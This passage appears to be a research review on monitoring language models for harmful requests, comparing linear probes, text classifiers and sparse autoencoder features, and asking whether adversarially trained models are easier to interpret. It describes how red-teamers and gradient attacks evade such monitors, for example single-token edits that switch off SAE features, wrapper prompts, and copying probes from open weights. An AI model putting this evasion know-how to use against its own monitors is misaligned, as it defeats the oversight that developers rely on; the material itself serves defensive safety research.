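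Such a probe adds almost no computation. They estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, earlier work at Anthropic by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that linear probes performed about as well as a classifier 2% of the size of the protected model.

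Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first tested the new probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from people trying to break the defences. About 1.4% of attacks got past it, only slightly more than got past a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. Averaging its score with the Haiku classifier's worked much better than either alone, and better than averaging two text classifiers. They used the test data to choose the weights for each average, which inflates these results somewhat, although equal weights did nearly as well.

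The averaging helps because the probe and the text classifier rank attacks less similarly than two text classifiers do. One likely reason is that Claude has to understand a disguised request to answer it, so the harmful meaning may appear in its activations even when another model reading the text misses it. This fits Youstra et al. (2025), which Kramár et al. cite as showing that probes defend better than language models against requests written in cipher.

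The final system is a cascade in which the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. Because the final score still includes the probe's, the system can catch an attacker who fools the classifier. If the threshold were 0, for example, a probe score of 4 and a classifier score of −3 would give 2.2 − 1.35 = 0.85, enough to flag the exchange. In a month of real traffic, in which the researchers recorded the system's decisions without acting on them, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The classifier stage therefore cleared more than 99% of the exchanges it checked.

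Paid red-teamers searched for universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most questions in a domain. In the table, an attack counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Costs are relative to the earliest system's.

| System | Relative cost | Red-teaming attempts | Serious attacks found | Serious attacks per million attempts |
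|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two text classifiers in a cascade | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Probe and text classifier in a cascade | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours on the version with the probe and found one serious attack, after 30 hours of work. No strategy got answers to all eight questions in that much detail. This result is more persuasive than a replay because the red-teamers were attacking a working defence and could revise whatever it blocked.

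The lower rate in the last row is weak evidence that the probe made the system harder to break. If the system with the probe had been as easy to break as the cascade of two text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have produced 1.7 serious attacks on average, and one or none about half the time. The researchers also changed the protected model between the two tests. The clear gain is in compute, which fell by a factor of eight with no sign that the system became weaker.

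The bounty programme may also miss attacks that a more determined group would find. Its participants found no universal jailbreak for the cascade of two text classifiers either, but experts outside the programme did, with much effort and automated tools.

### Accuracy on new inputs and resistance to attack

The case for more complex probes is strong when they are judged by accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. Rolling attention restored detection on prompts far longer than those in its training data, and polynomial classifiers beat linear ones on real user prompts with different labelling rules. When Alfano and colleagues trained probes only on synthetic conversations and tested them on ones from real use and outside vendors, the recurrent probe scored 0.698 on chunks and the stateless probe scored 0.647.

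Better training data helped more than the recurrent design. Replacing part of the synthetic data with examples from those other sources raised the recurrent probe's score from 0.698 to 0.836 and the stateless probe's from 0.647 to 0.774, with slightly fewer labelled chunks in total. The recurrent probe's advantage also depends on the task. On single requests with no earlier conversation, the recurrent and stateless probes scored 0.867 and 0.866, and all three text monitors did better than both probes at low false-alarm rates.

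High accuracy on unfamiliar inputs doesn't imply resistance to attack, because an attacker searches for inputs that the monitor gets wrong, while test prompts usually aren't chosen that way. A probe that misses 1% of a test set may work very well against ordinary misuse and still fail against someone who can find the kinds of prompts it misses. A more complex probe can remove some of these errors, but it may create others that the test set doesn't contain.

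None of the three developers made the comparison needed here, which is to run the same live attack against a simple and a complex probe on the same model. Alfano and colleagues list as an open question how well their probe would withstand a model that deliberately tries to evade it. The closest comparison uses attacks rewritten as stories, and the results are mixed. Some elaborate Gemini probes missed about half as many of these attacks as the plain averaging probe, while others did little better than it. The linear peak probe missed even fewer but raised many more false alarms. Bailey and colleagues reported at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026 that attackers with full access to a model have defeated both simple and complex activation monitors.

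Users of a hosted model don't have that access. Cunningham and colleagues' red-teamers could send only text, and the linear probe held up well against them as part of a cascade. For companies that host their models, a probe's simplicity has not yet proved to be a serious weakness.

### Secrecy, retraining and a second monitor

Keeping the model and probe secret limits what an attacker learns from each attempt. Someone who has both can compute how any change to a prompt affects the probe's score. A user of a hosted model learns only whether the system blocked the request, and may learn nothing if the company records an alarm and reviews it later. The tests described here did not measure how much secrecy slows an attacker.

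Keeping the model's weights secret probably matters more than keeping the probe secret. An attacker with the weights can collect harmful and harmless prompts and train a similar probe in minutes. The directions Joad and colleagues found barely changed when they resampled the prompts, so a copied linear probe might be close to the original. A complex probe could be harder to copy exactly, but an attack that works on an inexact copy may also work on the original.

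Retraining closes gaps that the developer knows about. When Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe on long prompts, the share of long attacks it missed fell from 87.9% to 1.3%. Its miss rate on attacks rewritten as stories fell only from 43.4% to 35.5%. A developer who retrains after every discovered attack can expect large gains on that attack and small ones on others. The benefit depends on whether the developer can find and fix attacks faster than people can invent them.

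More complex probes may benefit more from retraining on new attacks. Cunningham and colleagues trained their linear probe on about a quarter of their examples and found that more did not improve it. The recurrent probe was no better than the stateless probe with 10,000 labelled chunks, but it did better with more and was still improving at a million. The tasks differ, but a linear probe seems to reach its limit sooner, after which new examples of attacks can shift its boundary but not add detail to it. But developers also have to retrain any probe when the model changes, and a small linear probe is easier to replace.

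A second monitor helps most when it fails on different prompts from the first. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both when their errors are independent, but 10% still do when they miss the same attacks. Letting either monitor block a request also adds the second monitor's false alarms to the first's. A cascade avoids this by running the second monitor on requests the first one flags and blocking only those that both flag.

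Cunningham and colleagues measured the difference between their two monitors on attacks that people had written before the probe existed. An attacker who faces both monitors will look for prompts that fool both, and such prompts may be more common than we would expect if the monitors' errors were independent. But the attacker has to hide the request's meaning from a separate model that reads the text, keep the request clear enough for Claude to answer, and prevent its meaning from showing up in Claude's activations. Even a prompt that gets past every monitor may produce a poor answer, because disguising a request can lower the model's accuracy. Two attacks of this kind on an earlier system lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%.

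## Are sparse autoencoder features a safer thing to monitor?

A probe gives a score but no reason for it, so a developer who finds a missed attack may not know what to fix. A monitor built on SAE features such as "explosives" and "step-by-step instructions" would be easier to inspect, because people can label the features. It might also be harder to evade. If the features follow the meaning of a request, an attacker can keep "explosives" from activating only by asking about something else, which wouldn't get them a useful answer.

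The simplest monitor of this kind counts how many of its named features exceed a threshold. Suppose a harmful request activates ten of them. If one active feature triggers an alarm, the attacker has to switch off all ten, but many harmless prompts will trigger it too. If the alarm requires eight active features, there are fewer false alarms, but the attacker has to switch off only three. The monitor's resistance to attack therefore depends on how hard it is to switch off a feature without changing the request.

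### SAE probes are usually less accurate

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared SAE probes with ordinary probes, which are trained directly on the model's activations. They used 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they picked the SAE features (usually 16 or 128) whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and trained a linear classifier on those.

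They tested whether having SAE probes available helps a developer. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and measured its AUC on new data. In Gemma 2 9B, with plenty of training examples, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average AUC was slightly lower than when they chose among ordinary methods alone. SAE probes also brought no meaningful average gain when labelled examples were scarce, although named features might be expected to help most there because they leave fewer accidental patterns to learn. They brought no meaningful average gain with unbalanced classes either, and did no better than a plain probe when some of the labels were wrong.

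Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features often did worse than a plain linear probe when the test prompts differed from the training prompts. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", the best SAE feature had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on French translations of the prompts, and it did not respond to the French phrase. A person reading the feature's label, "mentions of living rooms", would not have guessed this. If a feature for explosives had the same limitation, an attacker could avoid it by switching to another language the model understands.

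Bricken and colleagues reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest the ordinary probes in that comparison were too weak. When they let SAE probes use every token in a prompt but restricted ordinary probes to the last token, SAE probes won on 19.6% of tasks. When they replaced the ordinary probes with attention probes, which can also combine information across tokens, this fell to 8.7%.

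*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports a similar result for monitoring how AI agents decide to use tools. In a preliminary comparison on gpt-oss 20B and Gemma 3 27B, plain probes beat SAE probes on every predictive measure. The paper's monitoring system still uses SAE probes because people can inspect their features. Smith and colleagues' finding about harmful intent is consistent with this, so the loss of accuracy doesn't seem confined to unusual tasks.

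Inspecting features can also lead to errors. Kantamneni and colleagues used language models to label features automatically. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". An auditor who trusted that label would misunderstand what the monitor was detecting.

### How much one token can change

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, by Li and colleagues, tests whether features follow meaning when someone is trying to separate the two. An SAE is robust, on their definition, if similar texts produce similar features and unrelated texts produce different ones. Let I(x) be the set of the k strongest features for text x. The distance between two texts' features is

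D(x, y) = 1 − |I(x) ∩ I(y)| / k

where the vertical bars count the features that both sets contain. If two texts share 70 of their 100 strongest features, the distance is 0.3. Robustness fails if someone can make D large by changing only a few tokens, or make D small for two texts that have little in common.

This definition uses the number of changed tokens as a rough measure of how much the meaning has changed. That is often reasonable, but adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. A robust SAE should respond to such a change, so a large shift in features isn't always a failure.

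The tests cover four scenarios, defined by the attacker's goal and target. The attacker tries either to move the features away from those of the original text, in any direction, or to match those of a chosen, unrelated text. The target is either the whole set of strong features or one particular feature, which the attacker tries to switch on or off. In each scenario, the attacker may replace or add only one token.

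Li and colleagues ran these tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3 8B, with SAEs of about 16,000 to 131,000 features. They used four datasets, one of which paired harmful instructions with harmless prompts. They searched for the most damaging token with a version of GCG that targeted the SAE's features instead of the model's answer.

On the harmful instructions, with the widest SAE for Gemma 2 9B, one token reduced the overlap with the original text's features to between 20% and 30%. When the attacker tried to imitate an unrelated text, the overlap with that text's features nearly doubled from below 30%. The attacker could therefore change a text's features much more thoroughly than copy another's. Attacks on individual features succeeded for more than 60% of those selected, and for about 90% when the goal was to switch a feature off. They consistently failed to switch on the features that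 were weakest for the original text, probably because many of these never activate on any input.

Li and colleagues also picked several features with clear, consistent labels and found texts that activated them strongly. Their attacks switched these features off too, which is direct evidence against the idea that recognisable features are hard to change.

The figures average over attacks on every position in the text, so an attacker who chose the best position would do better. On the other hand, each single-feature attack had to switch off only one feature, and a monitor that combines dozens should be harder to beat. The researchers also read the features at only one position, after a short added phrase that prompted the model to say what the text was about. A monitor that reads every token would have more chances to detect harm.

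### Did the model still understand the text?

If the added token had also confused the model, the change in SAE features would have accurately reflected that confusion. To check, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on each model's activations to detect the general topic of the text, such as whether it was harmful, and ran it on 600 of the altered texts. For harmful instructions, the share that the probe missed rose by 2.3 percentage points in Gemma 2 2B, 0.8 in Gemma 2 9B and not at all in Llama 3 8B. The largest rise on any dataset was 4.5 points. The models' own summaries of the altered texts also rarely mentioned the added token, although their wording sometimes changed.

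So the activations kept their broad meaning even though the list of features changed a great deal. This doesn't establish that a plain probe is harder to attack, because the attacks targeted the SAE and the probe faced only their side effects. A fair comparison would give an attacker the same budget against each monitor and require that the model still answer the harmful request.

Ordinary rewording also disturbed the features. When a language model replaced one word with a synonym, 66% to 73% of the strongest features stayed the same, depending on the model and the SAE. But no synonym switched any individually selected feature on or off. The strongest features therefore seem stable in normal use but easy for an attacker to remove. A developer who tested a monitor only on paraphrases would miss this weakness.

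### A small change can cross a cutoff

The likely cause is the step that makes an SAE sparse. Many SAEs are TopK SAEs, which compute a score for every feature, keep the k highest and set the rest to zero. Suppose k is 3, and a request gives these scores: "weapons" 3.00, "instructions" 2.10, "chemical names" 1.02 and "cooking" 1.00. A small change in wording lowers "chemical names" by 0.02 and raises "cooking" by 0.02. "Cooking" is now third, so the strength of "chemical names" drops from 1.02 to 0.

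If a monitor gives "chemical names" a weight of 2 and ignores "cooking", its score falls by 2.04. If it applied the same weight before the cutoff, its score would fall by only 0.04. But the scores before the cutoff are weighted sums of the activation's coordinates, so a monitor that adds them up is a linear probe. A linear probe's score doesn't jump in this way, because changing the activation by a vector δ changes the score by w·δ, where w is the probe's weight vector, and this is at most the length of w times the length of δ.

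The Gemma SAEs that Li and colleagues tested give each feature its own threshold instead of ranking features against each other. This means one feature can't displace another, but a feature just above its threshold can still drop abruptly to zero.

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with ordinary paraphrases. It defines a feature's sensitivity as the probability that the feature stays active when a text that activates it is reworded. In TopK SAEs for GPT-2, an early and much smaller language model, 94.1% of the active features nearest the cutoff dropped out after a paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. In one case, a paraphrase that kept the sentence's content moved a feature from rank 128, the last rank within the cutoff, to rank 155, so it was no longer active.

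Rare features, which Huang and colleagues define as those active on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, were affected most. Increasing k from 32 to 128 lowered their average sensitivity from 0.645 to 0.497, while the SAE's reconstruction of the activations improved. As k grows, the scores on either side of the cutoff lie closer together, so smaller changes can reorder them. Common features stayed much more stable. This is a problem for a safety monitor, because the features that identify a particular harm are probably rare in ordinary text.

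They also retrained the SAEs to keep a text's active features ranked above their nearest competitors after a paraphrase. This raised the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555 on texts not used to design the method, but made almost no difference on Gemma 2 9B. Even the improved GPT-2 SAE lost nearly half of its rare features when the wording changed. The researchers did not test deliberate attacks.

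A TopK SAE also allows only a fixed number of active features, so a newly active feature must push another out, as Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) point out in *Beyond a Bag of Features*. An attacker might be able to displace a feature for harm by adding harmless material, without rewording the request. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that extra context and wrappers around a prompt changed the set of active features more than small edits to the prompt did. Many jailbreaks are wrappers, such as a story in which a character needs instructions. However, this result does not show whether features for harm were among those lost, so the risk to a monitor remains a guess.

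People may also find it hard to judge when a set of features has changed in a way that matters. Bolik and colleagues compared the overlap between feature sets with human judgements about categories. In a small Gemma model, the feature sets grouped words into human categories no better than the raw activations did. The overlap between a word's features and those of its category's name was also almost unrelated to how typical people considered that member, such as a robin or a penguin among birds. Even if individual features have sensible labels, the whole list may be a poor guide to what a person would say has changed.

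### When the SAE is part of the model

SAEs have done better as defences than as monitors. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) replaced the activations at one middle layer of a model with an SAE's reconstruction of them, so later layers could use only what the SAE had kept. Across six models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, this lowered the median success rate of GCG from 55% to 19%. The median for BEAST, an attack that searches for a suffix without using gradients, fell from 19% to 10%.

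Keeping fewer features gave more protection. The researchers tested attack suffixes written for the unmodified Gemma 2 9B on versions with different SAEs. The attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time with about 11 active features per token and 21.2% of the time with 310. Protection also depended on the SAE's layer. With an SAE near the end of the model, 51.4% of these attacks succeeded. A very early one blocked almost all of them but made the model comply more often with harmful requests that had no suffix.

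These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' because the SAE is used differently. When an SAE only monitors the model, an attacker can scramble its features while the model still answers the request using its intact activations. When the SAE is part of the model, scrambling its features also damages the model's information about the request, so the attacker may get a useless answer.

It is less clear how much protection would remain against an attacker who adapts to the SAE. Saiyed and colleagues say in one place that their main comparison used attacks optimised against each version of the model, and in another that it used attacks transferred from the unmodified model. Attack suffixes are often finely tuned, so almost any change to the model might break suffixes optimised for the unmodified version. The gain was smaller on ready-made jailbreak prompts, which don't depend on such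 tuning. Their average success rate fell from 23% to 16% according to one automatic judge and from 45% to 41% according to another.

Two other defences use SAE features to steer the model. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* compares the features of a harmful request with and without a jailbreak around it, then shifts the features that differ. Across four models and thirteen attacks, this method balanced safety and usefulness at least as well as defences that edit raw activations, and clearly better than a comparable shift applied to the activations themselves. *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering* reports that its method increased refusals of harmful requests, kept refusals of harmless ones low, and remained robust against attackers with little or partial access to the model. SAE features can therefore help change a model's behaviour under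 attack, but such a defence can work well even if its features are too unreliable to raise alarms.

### Using features to explain an alarm

An SAE computes its features from the model's activation, so it can't add information about the request. If an attacker makes a harmful prompt's activation identical to a harmless one's, a plain probe and an SAE monitor at that layer will both fail. An SAE could still make the information easier for a classifier to learn, but SAE probes showed no such advantage on average, even with scarce data. The SAE's activation cutoff gives an attacker another way to change the monitor's score. Adding an SAE to a monitor that sits beside the model therefore usually lowers its accuracy somewhat, and probably its robustness too.

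A sparse autoencoder can still help a developer find mistakes in datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed a feature that responded to ungrammatical sentences but often did not match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Many of the labels were doubtful. A plain probe flagged the same kind of errors, but the single feature was more accurate on the sentences with wrong labels. A punctuation feature also led them to discover that AI-written text in another dataset was more likely to end with a full stop. A probe could use that difference to identify AI-written text without learning anything about writing style.

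A developer can get much of this benefit by using a plain probe to raise alarms and SAE features to investigate them. An attacker who scrambles the features would then make alarms harder to explain, but would still have to evade the probe to prevent them.

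## Are robust models harder or easier to interpret?

Researchers train sparse autoencoders because a model's features overlap, which makes them hard to tell apart. The same overlap may make models easier to attack. If it does, training a model to resist attacks could separate its features and make it easier to interpret and monitor. The evidence for this comes mostly from toy models and image classifiers, plus one recent experiment on a small language model.

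In most of this work, an attack is a small change to the input, chosen to cause a mistake. Adversarial training means training the model on inputs changed this way, paired with the right answers. A robust model makes few mistakes on such inputs.

### How overlap could help an attacker

When features are in superposition, strengthening one changes the apparent strength of every other feature whose direction overlaps with it. Researchers call this effect interference. If an activation is a sum of features with strengths aᵢ and directions vᵢ, its projection on the direction of feature j is

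aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vᵢ · vⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the feature's own strength, and the sum is the interference.

Suppose a feature for harm has a cosine of 0.1 with each of 50 other features, which are at right angles to one another. If one of the 50 weakens by 0.2, the projection on the harm direction falls by 0.02. If all 50 weaken by 0.2, it falls by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.0, although the request is as harmful as before. On ordinary prompts, changes of this size would have mixed signs and mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of about 0.14, but an attacker can search for a prompt that weakens all the features together.

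The shift would also distort the reading of a linear probe on the harm direction. A defender could instead read only the part of that direction at right angles to all 50 features. This removes the interference but keeps only 71% of the harm signal, and with enough overlapping features there may be no such part left.

### From weak features to overlapping ones

The idea that robust models might be easier to understand is older than this account of interference. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a classification problem with one strong feature, which is right 95% of the time, and many weak ones. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.03 in one class and −0.03 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Each is nearly useless alone, but their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a classifier that uses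 it is right more than 99% of the time. An attacker who shifts every weak feature by 0.06 toward the other class makes this classifier wrong just as often. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without this attack.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in their problem, any classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack. They also found a benefit of robustness when they mapped which pixels most affected the output of real image classifiers. The maps looked like noise for standard models but followed edges and other visible parts of the image for robust ones.

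In that problem, the attacker adds up many small shifts in the input. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows how the same thing can happen inside a network. Its toy model compresses a list of features into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct the list. Each reconstructed feature would normally depend only on the original one, but superposition makes it depend slightly on many others too, and an attacker can push on all of them. As superposition formed, the toy models became more than three times as vulnerable to attack, and their vulnerability closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

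### Does changing the overlap change robustness?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link between superposition and vulnerability to adversarial attacks in both directions. They trained 30 toy models to compress 100 features into 20 numbers. Models pack in more features when each one is rarely active, so the researchers controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often each feature was active. More superposition generally made the models more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped where the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. In the other direction, adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension.

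In a real network, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody has a way to set the amount of superposition. They compared versions of ResNet-18, an image classifier, trained against attacks of different strengths. SAEs with the same number of active features reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. Attacked images also activated many more SAE features than ordinary images, 351 compared with 126 in the last group of layers.

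Gorton and Lewis take low reconstruction error as a sign of low superposition, but it has other possible causes. For example, activations that vary mainly along a few directions are easier to reconstruct whether or not their features overlap. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't say how much superposition contributes to vulnerability in real models. They argue that if superposition is a primary cause, robustness research and interpretability research have closely aligned goals.

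Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, asked whether attacks have the form that interference predicts. Their toy classifier compresses evidence for several classes into fewer dimensions and picks the class with the most evidence. Let wₛ be the direction of the correct class and wₜ that of the class the attacker wants. The most damaging small attack changes the evidence for each class i in proportion to

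wᵢ · (wₜ − wₛ)

so it also changes the evidence for unrelated classes whose directions overlap with these two. Attacks found by gradient search had a cosine of 0.97 with this prediction for six classes in two dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. When the model had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no successful attack.

Overlap could also explain why attacks made for one model often work on another. In the toy classifiers, 5% of attacks transferred when the inputs were uncorrelated and each model arranged its features differently. When strong correlations in the inputs forced the models into nearly the same arrangement, 98% did. If language models behave similarly, an attacker could develop prompts on an open model and use them against a hosted one.

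The evidence from real image classifiers is more limited. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers, which are image models built much like language models. They tested these on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. When the layer had two dimensions, the overlap between class directions predicted well how an attack affected unrelated classes (a correlation of 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. Some attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so reducing the overlap at this layer did not remove the vulnerability. The researchers conclude that superposition is enough to create vulnerability but isn't necessary for it.

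Teo and colleagues' bottleneck made Llama 2 harder to steer, which suggests the opposite, but steering is a different kind of attack from altering the input.

### Robust training can remove features or add them

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) suggests that adversarial training may reduce overlap because the model stops representing some features. In the same kind of toy model, with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, adversarial training removed all 70 weak features and none of the strong ones at each of the four activity levels tested. Ordinary training removed no features at two of those levels.

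This result is unsurprising given how the data were designed. The strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones, and the attack could shift an input by a tenth of its average length, which is several times the largest value a weak feature could take. Keeping the weak features would therefore have helped the model little. Still, the experiment shows that a model can become easier to interpret because it represents less. This could make a monitor less effective if the model discards a weak feature that the monitor needs, such as a sign that a polite request has a harmful purpose.

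Adversarial training can also have the opposite effect. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured how many features a layer effectively uses. They trained an SAE on the layer and calculated each feature's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs. The number of effective features is

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one feature has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. Dividing F by the number of neurons in the layer gives the measure of superposition.

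If superposition were the main cause of vulnerability, adversarial training should lower F everywhere. In small image classifiers, Bereska and colleagues found that it as much as doubled F with two classes and lowered it by up to 60% with ten. The effect also depended on network width. The narrowest networks lost features on every task, while the widest gained them even with ten classes.

In ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut the number of effective features by up to half in early layers and raised it up to fourfold in deep ones. The increase disappeared when the researchers reduced the network to a quarter of its width. They suggest that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and removes features when it doesn't.

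This may explain part of the disagreement with Gorton and Lewis, who also used ResNet-18 but trained it on ImageNet, a much harder dataset with 1,000 classes. The two groups also measured superposition differently, so their results are only loosely comparable. It is hard to guess which case applies to a large language model, because its capacity and the variety of its task are both very large. A robust model with four times as many features could still be easy to monitor with a linear probe, but people would have more features to label and check.

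### Matched training on a language model

Elimadi's *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) tests the question on GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Elimadi trained two copies further on the same billion tokens in the same order, one normally (the standard model) and one adversarially (the robust model). The attack shifted each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token before the first layer, by up to a tenth of the average embedding's length. It used gradients to search for the shifts that made the text hardest to predict. Half of the robust model's training loss came from these altered inputs. After training, the attack raised the standard model's prediction loss by 1.64 and the robust model's by 0.36.

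The main task was to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is "Anna". Each model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one more than 99% of the time, so differences between their mechanisms are unlikely to be due to skill.

The robust model's activations were somewhat simpler. An SAE's reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the robust model when dictionary size and the average number of active features were the same. The gap was small but consistent across three SAEs trained for each model, and it grew to about 12% when activations were rescaled to a common length. The variance of the robust model's activations, which can be measured without an SAE, was also more concentrated in the leading directions.

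On the name task, the robust model had 26% fewer active SAE features at the relevant words than the standard model (1,196 versus 1,612). A researcher would need to examine 276 features in the robust model, compared with 343 in the standard one, to account for 90% of the features' estimated influence on the answer. These are similar shares of each model's active features (23% and 21%), so the robust model needs fewer features examined because fewer are active, not because their influence is more concentrated.

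One added token can scramble SAE features even when their reconstruction error is lower, so a lower error does not make them safe to rely on for monitoring. Reconstruction error also gives little information about how the model computes its answer, so Elimadi also measured the size of the circuit.

### Circuits and faithfulness

A circuit is a set of connections inside a model that is enough to reproduce a particular behaviour. Elimadi treats GPT-2 Small as a network of 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks joined by 32,491 connections, or edges. A gradient-based method estimates how much each edge affects the answer. The test keeps the k edges with the largest estimated effects and gives every other edge the value it would have if the two names in the sentence were swapped.

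Faithfulness measures how much of the original behaviour the circuit recovers. Let Y be the model's score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. The faithfulness of a circuit with k edges is

F(k) = (Y_circuit − Y_swapped) / (Y_full − Y_swapped)

where Y_full comes from the whole model on the original sentences and Y_swapped from the whole model on the swapped ones. For example, if Y is 4 on the original sentences and −4 on the swapped ones, a circuit that scores 3.2 has a faithfulness of 7.2/8 = 0.9. A faithful circuit is simple, in the sense of being easy to describe, if it has few edges.

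| Edges kept | Faithfulness, standard model | Faithfulness, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 512 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4,000 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 8,000 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| 16,000 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A circuit needs 1,000 edges to reach 90% faithfulness in the robust model and 4,000 in the standard model. To reach 95%, it needs 2,000 edges in the robust model and 16,000 in the standard model, about half of the whole network. At 70%, the standard model's circuit is smaller, with 512 edges compared with 1,000. Elimadi counts a circuit as faithful only if it reaches at least 85%, and at that level the two models tie. The robust model is therefore easier to describe only when the description must be almost complete.

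The fourfold gap in the number of edges needed for 90% faithfulness comes from a small difference in scores. With 1,000 edges, the robust model scores 91% and the standard model 87%, so only the robust model meets the target. If the target were 88%, the standard model would need 2,000 edges and the gap would be twofold.

The eightfold gap at 95% faithfulness is also uncertain, because the robust model's faithfulness falls from 0.97 with 2,000 edges to 0.92 with 4,000. Adding edges can lower faithfulness because the method ranks edges by the size of their effect, so it also includes edges that work against the right answer. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as more edges were added, the robust model would need 8,000 edges and the standard model 16,000, a twofold gap.

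The general pattern that robust models need fewer edges at high faithfulness is more reliable than these ratios. Elimadi trained six robust models with different attack strengths, and four passed a check that their robustness was not specific to a weak attack. All four needed at most 2,000 edges at both 90% and 95% faithfulness. In a second pair of models, trained on different text, the robust model needed 1,000 edges at 90% and 2,000 at 95%, while the standard model needed 4,000 and 8,000. The robust model in that pair also had the smaller circuit at 70%, so the standard model's smaller circuit at low faithfulness may be specific to the first pair.

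However, each set of training text had only one standard model, so an unusual training run could affect every comparison with that model. The circuit sizes also come from a single set of 200 prompts, with no estimate of how much they would change with another set.

A second task shows why the models must be equally skilled for this comparison. Elimadi also tested whether the models complete a range of years with a later year than the one it starts from. The robust model had 36% fewer active features on this task, but it also performed worse, scoring 0.44 compared with 0.67. Some of the missing features may therefore reflect a weaker skill instead of a cleaner mechanism. A safety-trained model that refused less firmly might seem simpler for the same reason.

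### How far the result reaches

GPT-2 Small is tiny by current standards and has no safety training, so it has no refusal mechanism. Choosing the right name is also a narrow grammatical task with one correct answer. Refusal covers many kinds of request, and its circuit might respond quite differently to adversarial training.

The attack also differs from a jailbreak. It shifts embeddings to points that usually match no real token, in order to make text harder to predict. An adaptive attacker has to write real text that gets a useful answer from the model without triggering a monitor. Elimadi did not attack a monitor, so the experiment does not show whether a monitor on the robust model would be harder to fool.

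A model that resists altered inputs may not resist attackers who edit the model itself. Showing that a circuit's edges are enough to reproduce a behaviour does not establish how many of them an attacker would have to cut to stop it. A compact circuit might be easier to delete, because the model has fewer other ways to produce the same answer. In that case, adversarial training could make refusal easier to understand and harder to jailbreak, but also easier to remove from an open model.

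### What a test on refusal would measure

A similar experiment on refusal could start with one chat model and train two groups of copies on the same data, the first group with ordinary safety training and the second with adversarial safety training such as ReFAT. Each group should contain several separately trained copies, to show how much models vary by chance. The researchers would compare only models that refuse harmful requests equally often, answer harmless requests that sound dangerous equally often, and have similar general abilities.

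They would then measure how hard the constraint is to break, since a small circuit is not necessarily secure. They would optimise prompt attacks against each model and estimate ablation directions separately for each. The number of directions an attacker has to remove would show whether refusal had become harder to control in the robust models.

To measure monitorability, the researchers would train new probes on each model and compare how many harmful requests the probes miss at the same low false-alarm rate. They would use test prompts whose vocabulary alone doesn't reveal which are harmful and which are harmless. The researchers would also need to attack each model and its probe together, counting an attempt as successful only if the model gives a useful harmful answer and the probe raises no alarm.

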